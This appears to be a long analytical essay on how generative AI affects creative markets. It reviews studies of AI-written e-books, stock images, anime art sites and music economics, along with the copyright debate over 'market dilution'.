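The Android store redesign that Ershov studied made games easier to find but not cheaper to develop. In March 2014, Google replaced six game categories with 18. Before that, someone looking for a card game like Uno had to browse a category full of slot machine games.

*Consumer Product Discovery Costs, Entry, Quality and Congestion in Online Markets* (Ershov, 2021), an early version of the study, compares games with other apps, whose categories stayed the same. The number of new games each month rose 34 percent relative to other apps, so developers evidently respond to the chance of being noticed as well as to the cost of making something. The new games were also worse on average, by measures such as user ratings.

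The redesign was worth 8.5 cents a month to each consumer, or nearly $100 million a year across the United States. About half of that came immediately, because consumers could browse the existing games more easily. The additional games would have been worth another 8.7 cents, but crowding and lower quality reduced that by about half (40 percent in Ershov's published version).

Crowding caused $44 million of damage a year in this store, compared with $7 million from lower quality, which is the usual focus of complaints about floods of cheap content. A shopper can skip a bad game, but a game that takes one of the few visible places in a list hides another that the shopper might have liked.

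However, more products don't always mean more searching. Waldfogel gives the example of a radio station with 100,000 listeners that plays a song ten times to find out whether they like it, which takes a million listens. A streaming service can try the song on a few people first, so finding the good songs could take less of the public's time than it used to, even with many more songs to test.

### Niche works or superstars?

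Two well-known theories make opposite predictions about what people choose when they can get almost anything. In *The Long Tail* (2006), the journalist Chris Anderson argued that obscure products would take a growing share of sales from hits. A local bookshop has room only for titles that sell reasonably well, while an online shop can list everything, and small sales of many titles add up.

The economist Sherwin Rosen had explained in 1981 why a few stars might take most of the market instead. People would rather hear one excellent singer than several decent ones, and a recording lets that singer reach everybody at almost no extra cost. A slightly more talented singer then earns far more. Moshe Adler, also an economist, argued in 1985 that stars could emerge without any difference in talent. People enjoy music more when they know about it and can discuss it with others, so they pick artists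 who are already popular.

Book sales have looked more like Anderson's long tail, spread across many titles, while music sales have looked more like Rosen's superstar market, concentrated on a few. Aguiar and Waldfogel cite an estimate that titles outside the top 100,000 made up around 40 percent of book sales in 2000. In their data on American music downloads in 2011, tracks outside the top 100,000 made up about 95 percent of the catalogue but less than 5 percent of sales. In app stores, too, a tiny share of publishers takes most of the revenue.

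Streaming broadened individual listeners' habits. In a study by Datta and colleagues, about 17 percent of the artists people heard in a week before joining Spotify were among the 100 most popular in their region. Six months after they joined, that share was about one percentage point lower, a drop too small to be sure of, while the share in the top 500 had fallen by a clearer 2.4 points. But they were also hearing about 32 percent more artists, so they were probably hearing more of the top 100 than before, along with many more artists outside it.

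People can explore more while the market stays top-heavy, because each listener's obscure choices differ from everyone else's while their popular choices overlap. The low cost of entering the market also helped produce some of the new stars. *Fifty Shades of Grey* started as the kind of niche book the long tail was expected to contain, and it became one of the biggest hits in publishing. Independent labels' gains in the album charts show the same pattern on a larger scale, with new names reaching the top while sales remained concentrated there.

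### Music's revenue falls and recovers

The file-sharing service Napster appeared in 1999 and let people copy almost any song without paying. American recorded-music revenue, adjusted for inflation, then fell by more than half. Waldfogel writes that most researchers now attribute most of the fall to unpaid copying. Films, television and books had no decline as severe. Video files were harder to download, and those industries offered legal digital versions fairly quickly, whereas Apple didn't open its music store until four years after Napster appeared.

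People still valued music, and many paid for it again once someone offered a convenient service. Worldwide recorded-music revenue grew from $14 billion in 2014 to $29.6 billion in 2024, according to *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (Rechardt, 2025). IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, reports in its *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) that revenue reached $31.7 billion in 2025, the eleventh year of growth in a row, and that 837 million people now use paid subscriptions. These global revenue figures are not adjusted for inflation.

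They also cover only what labels, distributors and artists receive, not the share that streaming services and shops keep, according to Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*. Paid subscriptions bring in 52.4 percent of the total, or about $20 a year per user, a modest sum for access to nearly all recorded music. The industry recovered by collecting it from hundreds of millions of people, including many who would never have spent $20 a year on albums.

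Some buyers still want physical copies of music. The trade magazine Music Week reports that revenue from physical formats rose 8 percent in 2025 and that vinyl records had their nineteenth straight year of growth.

People could also spend the money on concerts. Live music in the United States took in $4.35 billion in 2011, or 62 cents for every dollar of recorded-music sales. Studies that Waldfogel cites found that ticket prices had risen since music went digital, and that digital distribution helped sell tickets for relatively obscure artists. The second finding is more telling because stars might have raised their prices anyway, whereas an unknown band gains when people can hear its songs for free and then decide to see it live. Recordings can be copied without limit, so they can be given away to advertise concerts, where seats are scarce. Nobody has established how much of the money people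 stopped spending on albums went to concert tickets.

### What carries over to AI

AI companies are making it cheaper to produce new work in markets that already have enormous catalogues. If two-thirds of a year's new songs were worth only $10 million to American consumers in 2011, the next million songs are unlikely to be worth much more unless they offer something very different. What happened in the app store should also happen in these markets, because good work is hard to find in a crowded list, whether people or AI made the rest.

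The factor of 20 for surprise hits is harder to apply to AI, because before AI a person still had to do the creative work. The bigger savings then were often in distribution, although equipment got cheaper too. By the mid-2000s, a digital camera good enough for a professional-looking film cost about 1 percent as much as the cameras it replaced. Publishers had rejected some of the books that later reached readers through the Kindle, but the writers had spent months on them, which at least suggests they thought the books were worth writing. A person can generate an AI book in an afternoon without caring whether it is any good. But Reimers and Waldfogel point out that AI could also help skilled novelists write faster or better.

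Ready-made songs are already so cheap that AI can't repeat the change that led Spotify's new users to play 49 percent more music. The internet didn't cut the price of made-to-order works in a comparable way, and none of these earlier markets shows how many people will want a song about their grandmother when it costs eight cents.

When recordings stopped making money, human musicians could go on tour. AI-made acts mostly lack that option because they have no singer to put on a stage, though their owners can use the songs to advertise something else.

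## Are AI-written books taking readers from other books?

AI-written books are probably taking some readers from other books, but the loss looks modest so far and nobody has measured it directly. The two closest studies, both from 2026, seem to disagree. Reimers and Waldfogel studied every kind of e-book on Amazon and found that readers had gained a little, while established authors were publishing more than before. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues studied self-published novels and found that those with no AI text were earning less per book.

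### How many new books are AI-written?

Reimers and Waldfogel counted about ten million English-language e-books released between 2020 and 2025, using Amazon's search pages, which show the number of releases in each category each month. Monthly releases stayed at around 100,000 until mid-2022 and passed 300,000 in late 2025. Practical nonfiction grew fastest. Travel had nine times as many releases in its busiest month of 2025 as in its busiest month of 2022, and self-help had five times as many, while education and teaching had slightly fewer.

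To see how much of the growth came from AI, the researchers ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 of these books through Pangram, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a passage. They counted a book as AI if Pangram found any AI text in its preview. Pangram classified about 95 percent of the previews as either entirely human or entirely AI.

| Year | New e-books | AI share detected | AI share if AI explains all growth since 2022 | Books with no AI detected |
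|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Near 0 | n/a | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% | 1.45 million |

The detected shares are yearly averages, and the monthly share passed 60 percent during 2025. The fourth column is a check on the detector. It shows what the AI share would be if people had kept writing as many books as in 2022 and AI accounted for the rest, and it roughly matches Pangram's results. Pangram also flagged almost nothing from 2020 to 2022, when few authors had software that could write a book, so it seldom mistakes human prose for AI.

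In tests on passages of known origin, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04 percent of human passages and missed 0.14 percent of AI ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues ran the full text of each book through Pangram in pieces and put a book in their "no AI text" group only if Pangram classified every piece as human-written, so even rare errors can put a novel in the wrong group. If a novel has 250 pieces and each has a 0.04 percent chance of a false alarm, about one in ten entirely human novels would have at least one and land in the "light AI text" group. Almost none would reach the group with more than 25 percent AI text, so that group is much more reliable.

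Missed AI text is harder to rule out, because an author who wants to pass the text off as human-written can rewrite the output or disguise it with software. Chakrabarty and colleagues also count a piece as AI-written whenever Pangram doesn't label it human-written, so a novel that a person drafted and AI polished could end up in the group with the most AI text.

### Many books, few readers each

Reimers and Waldfogel had no sales figures for most of their books, so they used each book's number of ratings instead. In a separate set of Amazon e-books with estimated sales, the correlation between ratings and sales reached 0.6 about seven months after release. This correlation is strong enough for comparing large groups of books, but not for judging a single title. Older books have had longer to collect ratings, so the researchers checked the counts in February and April 2026 and used the growth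 in between to project how many ratings each book would have six years after release. For the newest books, they projected six years of ratings from about four months.

By this measure, an AI book gets 61 percent fewer ratings than a human-written book from the same category and month. Its ratings are also slightly lower, averaging 4.22 stars against 4.46.

Much of the gap in the number of ratings between AI and human-written books comes from which authors use AI. In eight narrow subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel studied more closely, more than 40 percent of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI, compared with about 10 percent for authors who had published before. Among the experienced authors, the less successful ones used it more. Among books by the same author, the AI ones got 35 percent fewer ratings in 2023 and 29 percent fewer in 2025, but that change is too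 small to be sure of. The gap between all AI books and all human-written books in these subcategories shrank more clearly, from 89 to 78 percent.

The extra books improved the choice for readers who look beyond the bestsellers. The 200 most popular new books in a category each month were no better in categories where releases grew faster, but below about 600th place, a 10 percent increase in releases was associated with about 12 percent more ratings for the book at any given rank. Books this far down the rankings sell modestly. In their January 2026 draft, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that the 1,000th-ranked book in a category and month sells 397 copies on average over five years, and that half the books at that rank sell 57 or fewer.

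Chakrabarty and colleagues used actual daily sales data collected by one of the five biggest publishers. They started with self-published genre fiction from January 2023 to March 2026 and dropped titles that never ranked better than 1.5 million on Amazon, which removed books that hardly anyone bought. From the rest they drew a random sample of 14,419 books, about 60 percent of which were some kind of romance. Buyers were not told whether any of the books contained AI text. The table covers each book's advance orders and its first 90 days on sale.

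| AI text in the book | Share of titles | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

A book with more than 25 percent AI text sold about half as many copies as a book with none, at a price about 8 percent lower. The 25 percent cutoff is arbitrary, but the pattern holds at other cutoffs. For example, books with more than 50 percent AI text made up 15 percent of titles but 7.9 percent of sales.

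A few of the AI-heavy books sold very well. The most successful brought in $643,000 on about 80,000 copies in a year, and one author name took in $1.7 million from eight titles, before Amazon's commission. But AI-heavy books made up only 10 percent of the best-selling twentieth of the sample. Their share of sales rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20 percent in the second quarter of 2026.

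That 20 percent leaves out books published before 2023 and nearly all books from traditional publishers, so it is not a share of all book buying. For example, it doesn't count a ten-year-old thriller bought in May 2026.

### How much readers gained

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated the benefit to readers with the nested logit model described earlier, in which similar books compete more closely with each other than with other ways to spend time. For each year, they compared consumer surplus from all new books with surplus from only those in which they detected no AI. AI books raised consumer surplus by 0.4 percent in 2023, 3.3 percent in 2024 and 7.2 percent in 2025.

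Working backward from these figures gives a rough idea of how much people read AI books. New books take up only a small part of the market in the model, so surplus grows by a factor of about

(1/(1 − a))^(1 − σ)

where a is AI books' share of all use of new books and σ is how closely books compete, which Reimers and Waldfogel set at 0.443. A gain of 7.2 percent then requires an a of about 12 percent. So AI books made up 53 percent of new titles in 2025 and attracted around 12 percent of the use.

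The model also implies that, with σ at 0.443, new human-written books had about 5 or 6 percent fewer readers in 2025 than they would have had without AI books. The loss is 3 or 4 percent with σ at 0.25, and 9 or 10 percent with σ at 0.75. Reimers and Waldfogel did not estimate σ from what happened when AI books arrived, so these figures depend on the assumption that AI books take readers from other books.

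The model also treats every book from earlier years as part of the outside option, so if a reader picks up an AI mystery instead of an old Agatha Christie, it counts as new reading. The 7.2 percent is a gain on the surplus from one year's new books, so the percentage gain on all the books people could read is smaller. Some of the AI books would also exist without AI, since authors who now use it might have written something anyway.

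The January draft gave a much larger gain, of a quarter to a half. Reimers and Waldfogel had not yet run the AI detector, so they compared two imaginary worlds, one where all existing books came from publishing like that of 2020 to 2022 and one where they all came from publishing like that of 2023 to 2025. With equal numbers of books, readers in the second world were 13 percent worse off, because the average book was less popular. They were 24 percent better off if the second world had twice as many books, and 53 percent better off if it had three times as many, the rate reached in late 2025.

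The January draft modeled a doubling or tripling of the number of books by drawing repeatedly from everything released between 2023 and 2025. About 60 percent of those books had no AI text, so the calculation also doubled or tripled the human-written books, which people read most. In reality, the number of human-written books hardly grew. The May revision adds only the AI books to a fixed set of human-written ones, which is a much better measure of AI's effect. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the research bureau that issues the paper, casts further doubt on the large figures. It gives a gain of about 10 percent for a tripling, compared with 53 percent in the January draft.

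### Testing the claim of dilution

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books have diluted the market, so each book earns less. In their sample, the number of books with sales in a quarter grew 19.2-fold between early 2023 and early 2026, while quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book fell by more than half.

However, the sample contains only books released since January 2023, so titles and sales both start near zero, and titles would grow faster than sales even if nothing in the market had changed. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each sells 100 copies in its first quarter and 10 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 titles sell 10,000 copies. In the thirteenth, 1,300 titles sell 22,000 copies. The number of titles has grown 13-fold and sales 2.2-fold, so sales per title have dropped by 83 percent without any AI or any loss of interest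 among readers.

Releases did speed up. The catalogue grew 38.3-fold over this period, but would have grown only 13-fold at a constant pace. However, the gap between 19.2 and 8.9 is not evidence of dilution, because the gap in the example is even wider.

The catalogue also started very small. If it grew 38.3-fold to reach 14,419 books, it began with about 376, perhaps a dozen of them science fiction. This undermines another of the study's findings, that AI-heavy books took a growing share of each genre's top 25 places, because the lists rank only the books in the sample, and some genres can't have had 25 in early 2023.

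A separate comparison avoids these problems. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared what books from 2023 and books from 2025 earned in their first 90 days, so every book had the same amount of time to sell. They counted only books that sold at least one copy. Among books with no AI text, average revenue fell in seven of the eight genres. Weak AI books can't have lowered this average, because it excludes them.

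The drop in revenue per book is probably real, but AI may not be the whole cause. Revenue per book rose in 2024 before falling, for books with and without AI text, even though AI books were spreading the whole time.

The group of books without AI text may also have changed. If successful authors started using AI for a few passages, their books moved into another group, and the average for the remaining books fell even though no author lost readers. The average would also fall if more AI books went undetected in 2025 than in 2023, because their weak sales would be counted with those of human-written books.

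Chakrabarty and colleagues argue against a general slump mainly because revenue for books without AI text rose 35 percent in fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, the genre where AI arrived latest and spread least. Dilution by AI books would produce this pattern, but so would a fashion for fantasy, and this is only one genre out of eight.

They also found that books without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places where AI-heavy books were rarest and 63 percent where AI-heavy books were most common. Some drop is unavoidable because the list always has 25 places, so a new book can enter only by pushing out another. Sales have no such limit, so books without AI text could lose places without losing buyers.

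Books without AI text had a smaller lead in genres with more books on Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's $12-a-month reading subscription. The researchers suggest that this is because subscribers choose from one shared pool of books, so each new AI-heavy book competes for the same borrowings. But they compared only a handful of genres and don't claim that the subscription caused the difference. Their sales data don't separate purchases from borrowing, and they calculate revenue by multiplying every unit by the book's price. If the units include borrowed books, the revenue figures are not what readers spent.

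There is solid evidence that AI-heavy books reach paying readers, that a few are hits, and that on average they sell much less than other books. The fall in launch revenue for human-written books is decent evidence that something has gone wrong for authors in these genres. Competition from AI is a plausible part of the cause, but how large a part is unknown. Tracking the same authors' sales from before 2023 would help, because it would remove the problem of books moving between groups.

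### Why the studies disagree about authors

The claim that AI has not displaced established authors is based on how many books they publish. Reimers and Waldfogel collected all 479,650 e-books released between 2008 and 2025 in eight subcategories, including fantasy, economics and mysteries with female detectives. They tracked authors who started publishing between 2010 and 2022, allowing for the usual decline in output as careers go on. These authors' output was steady until mid-2023 and rose from 2024. According to the abstract of Reimers and Waldfogel's newest revision, established authors' output of books without AI stayed stable, so the growth came from books with AI.

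These figures don't measure authors' earnings. Someone who still publishes three novels a year but sells half as many copies of each as before would not count as displaced. Falling income could take years to reduce the number of books published, because many self-published authors have other income or write for pleasure, and a novelist halfway through a series may finish it even if sales are poor.

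Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the money made by different books from different years, but did not track anyone's income over time. An author who earned less per book could have made up for it by writing more books. Rogelberg (2026) wrote in Fortune (*‘They’re likely to get squeezed’*) that the flood of AI books was coming "at the expense of paychecks for human authors", which is a stronger claim than the data support.

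The studies also cover different books. Reimers and Waldfogel include cookbooks, textbooks and novels from big publishers, along with the many titles that almost nobody buys. AI-written books are more likely to harm self-published romance, because its readers get through many similar books and care about price. A loss there could easily go unnoticed in an average over 30 categories. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the typical human-written book attracted about as many ratings in 2025 as in earlier years, but a loss of 5 percent would be hard to see in data this noisy.

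Both sets of findings could be true, because established authors may be publishing as much as before while some of them, mostly in popular genres, earn less from each book.

Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked 824 author names and found that only 311 published faster in the year after their first AI-heavy book than before it. Among the 385 that went on to release more AI-heavy books, 287 sped up. A few names published dozens of books a year, and because one person can write under several names, the most prolific authors may publish even more than these counts show.

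### "Market dilution" in copyright law

The effect on human authors matters in court because AI companies trained their models on copyrighted books, often without permission. In the United States, copying without permission is legal if it counts as fair use. R Street Institute's *Market Dilution or Market Delusion* (2026) lists the four factors judges weigh: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the original's market or value.

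Authors can show market harm most easily if a model reproduces their books for people who would otherwise have bought them. Under the broader theory of market dilution, training a model on books harms their market because the model can then produce huge numbers of competing books, even if none of them copies any of the originals. The US Copyright Office endorsed this theory in a 2025 report on AI training.

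Judge Vince Chhabria considered whether AI-written books could dilute the market for other books in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case he decided in June 2025. The comedian Sarah Silverman, the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates and other authors had sued over Meta's Llama models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the decision, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Chhabria rejected two other arguments about harm, finding that Llama did not reproduce a meaningful amount of the authors' books and that the authors had no right to control a market for licensing books as training data. He found the dilution argument more promising and expected the damage to differ by type of work.

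But the authors had hardly argued the point and had no good evidence, so Meta won. Chhabria wrote that the finding on harm "may be in significant tension with reality", according to Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit*. The judge also stressed that the ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, Publishers Weekly reported.

Another judge in the same district, William Alsup, had rejected the dilution theory that same week in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The law firm Fenwick lists this disagreement among the main differences between the two rulings. One objection to the theory is that copyright protects what an author wrote but does not protect the author from competition. If a novelist reads a hundred romances and writes a better one, the other novelists have no legal claim over lost sales. Supporters reply that their complaint is about the copying that made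 the competition possible, and that no human could produce so many competing books.

The argument has now moved to New York, where Judge Sidney Stein is hearing combined lawsuits by newspapers, publishers and authors against OpenAI and Microsoft. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, counts 56 briefs from outside groups, of which at least 44 discuss dilution. The Association of American Publishers warned of lost revenue and visibility. Unions quoted an early OpenAI employee who predicted that better models would make genre novelists more worried about AI replacing them on Amazon. On the other side, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argued that the author of the *Bridgerton* novels has no right to keep competing romances off the market unless they infringe her copyright. Kang writes for Authors Alliance, which calls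 dilution "ordinary competition" and filed a brief against the theory.

An article in Lawfare objects on more practical grounds that new kinds of media have sometimes enlarged the market for older works and that courts should not presume the opposite. This is a fair point about the burden of proof, and it makes the sales data more important.

The case was still open in late November 2026. In September, a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on whether AI training was fair use, and decided that it was not. Ross Intelligence had used material from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a competing legal search engine. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) thinks the court's reasoning threatens other AI companies. Madigan works for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners and filed a brief against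 OpenAI. But Ross competed directly with Thomson Reuters, which is a more familiar kind of harm than a large number of new novels by other people.

In *Kadrey*, Chhabria wanted to know whether AI books compete with human-written ones and how much that competition reduces sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues have good evidence that the two compete in genre fiction, because they appear side by side on Amazon without labels. They also write that their study "documents the depressive effect" of AI books on sales, but concede elsewhere that their comparisons show only associations. If a court takes dilution seriously, the parties will probably argue at length about whether those associations show that AI books caused lost sales.

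Even firm proof of lost sales would not show how much of the loss came from copying the books in the lawsuit. If a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books could write romances that sell equally well, the authors would face the same competition without any infringement. Chakrabarty and colleagues offer some evidence on how much AI novels borrow. They searched for phrases of at least five words, such as "puff out my cheeks like a demented chipmunk", that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases covered 41.6 percent of the text of the 200 top-earning AI-heavy books, compared with 19.1 percent of the text of books that had won or been shortlisted for literary prizes. But they also covered 37.2 percent of the text of the top-earning self-published books with no AI text, so most of the overlap seems to come from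 the way popular genre fiction is written, with or without AI.

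## Do image buyers choose AI-made pictures?

Many buyers choose AI-made pictures even when they are clearly labeled, but human artists have fared very differently across markets. On a large stock-image site, perhaps a quarter of AI pictures' sales replaced sales of human-made ones. On a fan-art site, people's drawings got less attention soon after a good image generator appeared. On a Chinese site for commissioned portraits, existing artists got several times as many orders, at much lower average prices.

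### Pictures for business

A stock-image site licenses ready-made photographs and illustrations to customers who don't want to hire a photographer. According to Waikar (2025), *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, typical customers need a picture for a blog post or a business pamphlet. The blogger, rather than the blog's readers, chooses the picture, and wants one that fits the post, carries no legal risk and hasn't already been used widely online, partly because fresh pictures help a page rank higher in search results. Who made it matters less than it would for a painting in the living room. Strong sales of AI stock pictures are therefore good evidence that businesses will accept them, but weaker evidence that people enjoy looking at them.

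On the site that Goldberg and Lam studied, customers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of pictures, and every picture costs the same. On a $30 plan for ten pictures, the artist earns $1 for each one the customer uses. AI pictures can't undercut human ones on price, so a buyer who picks one must find it more suitable or come across it first.

In December 2022, the site announced that artists could sell AI pictures if they labeled them, and the policy took effect six months later. Artists who hide their use of AI risk losing their account and every picture in it. For legal reasons, the site still doesn't allow artists to use AI in pictures that show real brands or illustrate the news.

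That exception gave Goldberg and Lam a comparison group. Pictures of tennis balls might have sold better in 2023 for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a change in the site's search engine, but those reasons should also have affected pictures of Starbucks, where the site allowed no AI. If sales of Starbucks pictures rose 10 percent and sales of tennis-ball pictures rose more, the researchers would attribute only the difference to AI. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts the change in one group from the change in another.

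The study covers 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brands, and about 3.3 million pictures. Its comparison of branded pictures with the others is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without AI. They seem to have done so before December 2022, even though 82 percent of new branded pictures sold, compared with 24 percent of the others. Artists could also have biased the comparison by moving into branded pictures to avoid competing with AI. To guard against this, Goldberg and Lam tried other comparison groups and got similar results.

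Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates of AI's effect:

| | All pictures | Pictures made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New pictures | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Quality | +10% | +2% |

These figures imply that for every 100 pictures the site would have sold without AI, it sold 182 with it, of which 72 were human-made and 110 AI-made. About a quarter of the AI-made sales (28) replaced sales of human-made pictures, and about three-quarters (82) were extra.

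Human-made pictures lost sales partly because artists uploaded fewer of them and partly because each one was less likely to sell. Goldberg reports that the chance of a sale fell by 5 percent, but this fits the other figures only if it means a drop of five percentage points from about a third. If so, each cause explains about half of the loss. Some of the artists who stopped uploading human-made pictures may have switched to AI. Others cut back before they faced much competition, since human uploads fell by about 14 percent in the six months between the policy's announcement and its start.

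### How much of the extra demand is real?

The 82 extra sales probably overstate the new demand, because they don't include sales of older pictures. The 2025 draft of the study defines a "sale" as a newly uploaded picture that has sold at least once. The site holds nearly half a billion images and videos. If a blogger buys a new AI picture instead of a human-made photograph from 2019, the purchase adds to the apparent growth in sales even though it only replaces the sale of an older picture.

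The draft also gives every search term the same weight, so a doubling for "road rage" counts as much as a doubling for a subject with ten times the sales. Because AI had its largest proportional effects on terms with few pictures, this weighting may help explain why the draft reports that AI made 36 percent of new pictures after the change, while its estimates imply about 63 percent. The 36 percent figure may also include the months before the policy took effect.

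The estimated split between new and lost sales also differs between versions. Converted to ordinary percentages, the 2025 estimates were a 48 percent rise in total sales and a 32 percent fall in sales of human-made pictures. That would mean about 40 percent of AI sales replaced sales of human-made pictures. Extra downloads also don't necessarily mean extra spending, because a subscriber with unused downloads pays nothing more for another picture.

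The researchers measured quality by how likely a picture was to sell, as predicted by software trained on sales from before AI arrived. The small rise in quality among human-made pictures suggests that weaker artists left. AI's effect on variety is less clear. To measure variety, the researchers converted each picture into a list of about a thousand numbers, so that similar pictures have similar lists. In the 2025 draft, AI pictures often fell outside the range of existing ones and raised overall variety. Goldberg now emphasizes that AI pictures cluster tightly, which limits their value to buyers, and that human artists have moved into niches.

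Human production fell less in markets dominated by pictures of people. In their draft, Goldberg and Lam find that it fell by 17 percent in those markets and 23 percent elsewhere, even though total production rose more in those markets, by about 145 percent compared with 87 percent. The site requires signed permission from anyone who appears in a picture. Goldberg and Lam suggest that photographers who have that permission can offer buyers legal safety that AI pictures lack.

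### Free pictures and limited attention

Visitors to Pixiv look at anime- and manga-style art for free, so cheaper production can't lower the price they pay. Artists there compete for attention, and some make money from it by selling subscriptions, commissions or printed books.

On October 3, 2022, the American company Anlatan released NovelAI, an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, AI made 22 percent of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4 percent of new comics. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the need for a comic to show the same character, with the same hair and clothes, in panel after panel. NovelAI could give a different result each time a user entered the same prompt. Comic artists therefore faced much less competition from it, so the researchers used them as the comparison group, much as Goldberg and Lam used branded pictures.

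Illustrators already on the site uploaded about 10 percent fewer pictures after the launch, relative to comic artists. New bookmarks per illustration fell by between 28.5 and 32.4 percent. Visitors bookmark a picture to add it to their own collection, so bookmarks are a fair measure of interest.

The most prolific 1 percent of illustrators cut their uploads the most, by about 15 percent, and those who linked to places where they sold work also made larger cuts than average. The less prolific half posted about 7 percent more, perhaps because some used AI for sketches. Hardly any existing artists switched to posting mainly AI pictures. Newcomers posted about 90 percent of the AI work, at 15 pictures a month each, compared with 1.6 for the typical established illustrator.

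Competition from AI seems to explain at least part of the lost attention, because illustrations of characters from franchises with more AI pictures lost more bookmarks. Uploads showed the same pattern, but so weakly that it could be chance. The most exposed illustrators began drawing characters from more franchises and avoiding tags that were common on AI pictures.

However, AI pictures probably did not receive all the bookmarks that human illustrations lost. AI pictures made up 22 percent of new illustrations. If total bookmarks had stayed the same and each AI picture had attracted as many as a human one, human illustrations would have lost at most 22 percent of their bookmarks. The estimated loss is larger, so either newcomers' AI pictures were more popular than human ones, or something else widened the gap, such as visitors growing tired of searching through AI pictures and turning to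 comics.

Visitors did like some of the AI work. Among established artists, AI illustrations collected about 63 bookmarks a month in their first three months, compared with 75 for illustrations without AI. Those artists already had followers, so the comparison may make AI illustrations look more popular than they would otherwise be.

The data end in March 2023. Newer image generators are much better at keeping a character looking the same across pictures, so comic artists may no longer be protected.

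### When cheaper portraits bring more customers

In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) used a software leak to study a large Chinese site where customers commission pictures from freelance artists. Three days after NovelAI's image generator came out, hackers stole the software and released it for anyone to download. Few people in China could use foreign image generators before then. The leaked software made only anime-style pictures, so the researchers compared orders for anime character portraits with orders for wallpaper, using about 197,000 records from January 2022 to February 2023.

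They report that the average price of a portrait fell 64 percent, the number of orders rose 121 percent, and revenue rose 56 percent. These can't all be ordinary percentages, since a 64 percent price cut with 121 percent more orders would reduce revenue by a fifth. They are consistent if read as changes in logarithms, which are common in such calculations. On that reading, the price fell by about 47 percent, orders rose by about 235 percent, and revenue rose by about 75 percent.

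Buyers spent more in total at the lower price, so demand was elastic. For changes this large, economists divide the logarithmic change in quantity by the logarithmic change in price, which gives an elasticity of about −1.9. The table applies this elasticity to a made-up market that starts with 100 orders at $100 each, and compares the result with a market where demand is inelastic.

| | Average price | Orders | Revenue |
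|---|---|---|---|
| Before the leak | $100 | 100 | $10,000 |
| After, with an elasticity of −1.9 | $53 | 335 | About $17,700 |
| After, with an elasticity of −0.5 | $53 | 138 | About $7,300 |

The true response to price may differ, because the average price can fall without anyone paying less for the same thing. If the 100 original customers kept paying $100 and 235 new ones paid $33 for something simpler, the average would also be $53. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this explanation, since nearly all the growth came from cheap personal orders, while the price and number of commercial orders stayed fairly stable. People who had never considered commissioning a portrait of a favorite character may have done so once it cost a third as much.

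Artists who had joined the site before the leak won 97 percent of the orders after it. That would be about 325 orders for every 100 before the leak, so established artists as a group gained work. Individual artists may still have lost customers to faster colleagues. Filling more than three times as many orders for 75 percent more money benefits artists only if AI saves them a lot of time.

The study is a weak basis for predictions about other markets. It compares two kinds of picture over about five months, so a new game or show that made anime characters more popular that winter would look like an effect of AI. Newcomers had little time to build a reputation. Customers also had to install the leaked software and learn to write prompts if they wanted to use it themselves, which gave them a reason to pay someone else. Today a customer can get a portrait from a chatbot in under a minute for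 a few cents. Demand for cheap portraits is probably still elastic, but much less of the money has to go to artists.

### New demand or lost work?

| Market | Human artists | Total | New demand as a share of AI's gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock pictures | 28% fewer sales | 82% more sales | At most three-quarters |
| Pixiv illustrations | About 30% fewer bookmarks per picture | Not estimated | Unknown, probably small |
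| Commissioned portraits | Established artists won 97% of orders | About 235% more orders | Nearly all |

The same software helped established artists in one anime market and hurt them in the other. On the Chinese site, price had kept people from ordering, and artists could use AI to serve them. On Pixiv, the pictures were already free, and newcomers used AI to compete for visitors' limited time. Stock pictures fall in between, because buyers had more to choose from but the price per picture didn't change.

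The measures also differ. Bookmarking an image is free, downloading a stock image uses up part of a subscription, and commissioning one costs money. Only the Chinese study shows buyers spending more in total, but it covers the shortest period and has the weakest comparison.

### What stock-image companies earn now

All three studies cover sites where people look for pictures or artists, so they miss customers who make their own pictures instead. Goldberg and Lam thought stock-image buyers were unlikely to do this, because they pay largely for clear ownership and legal safety. Company accounts from 2026 suggest that many smaller customers have stopped paying for them.

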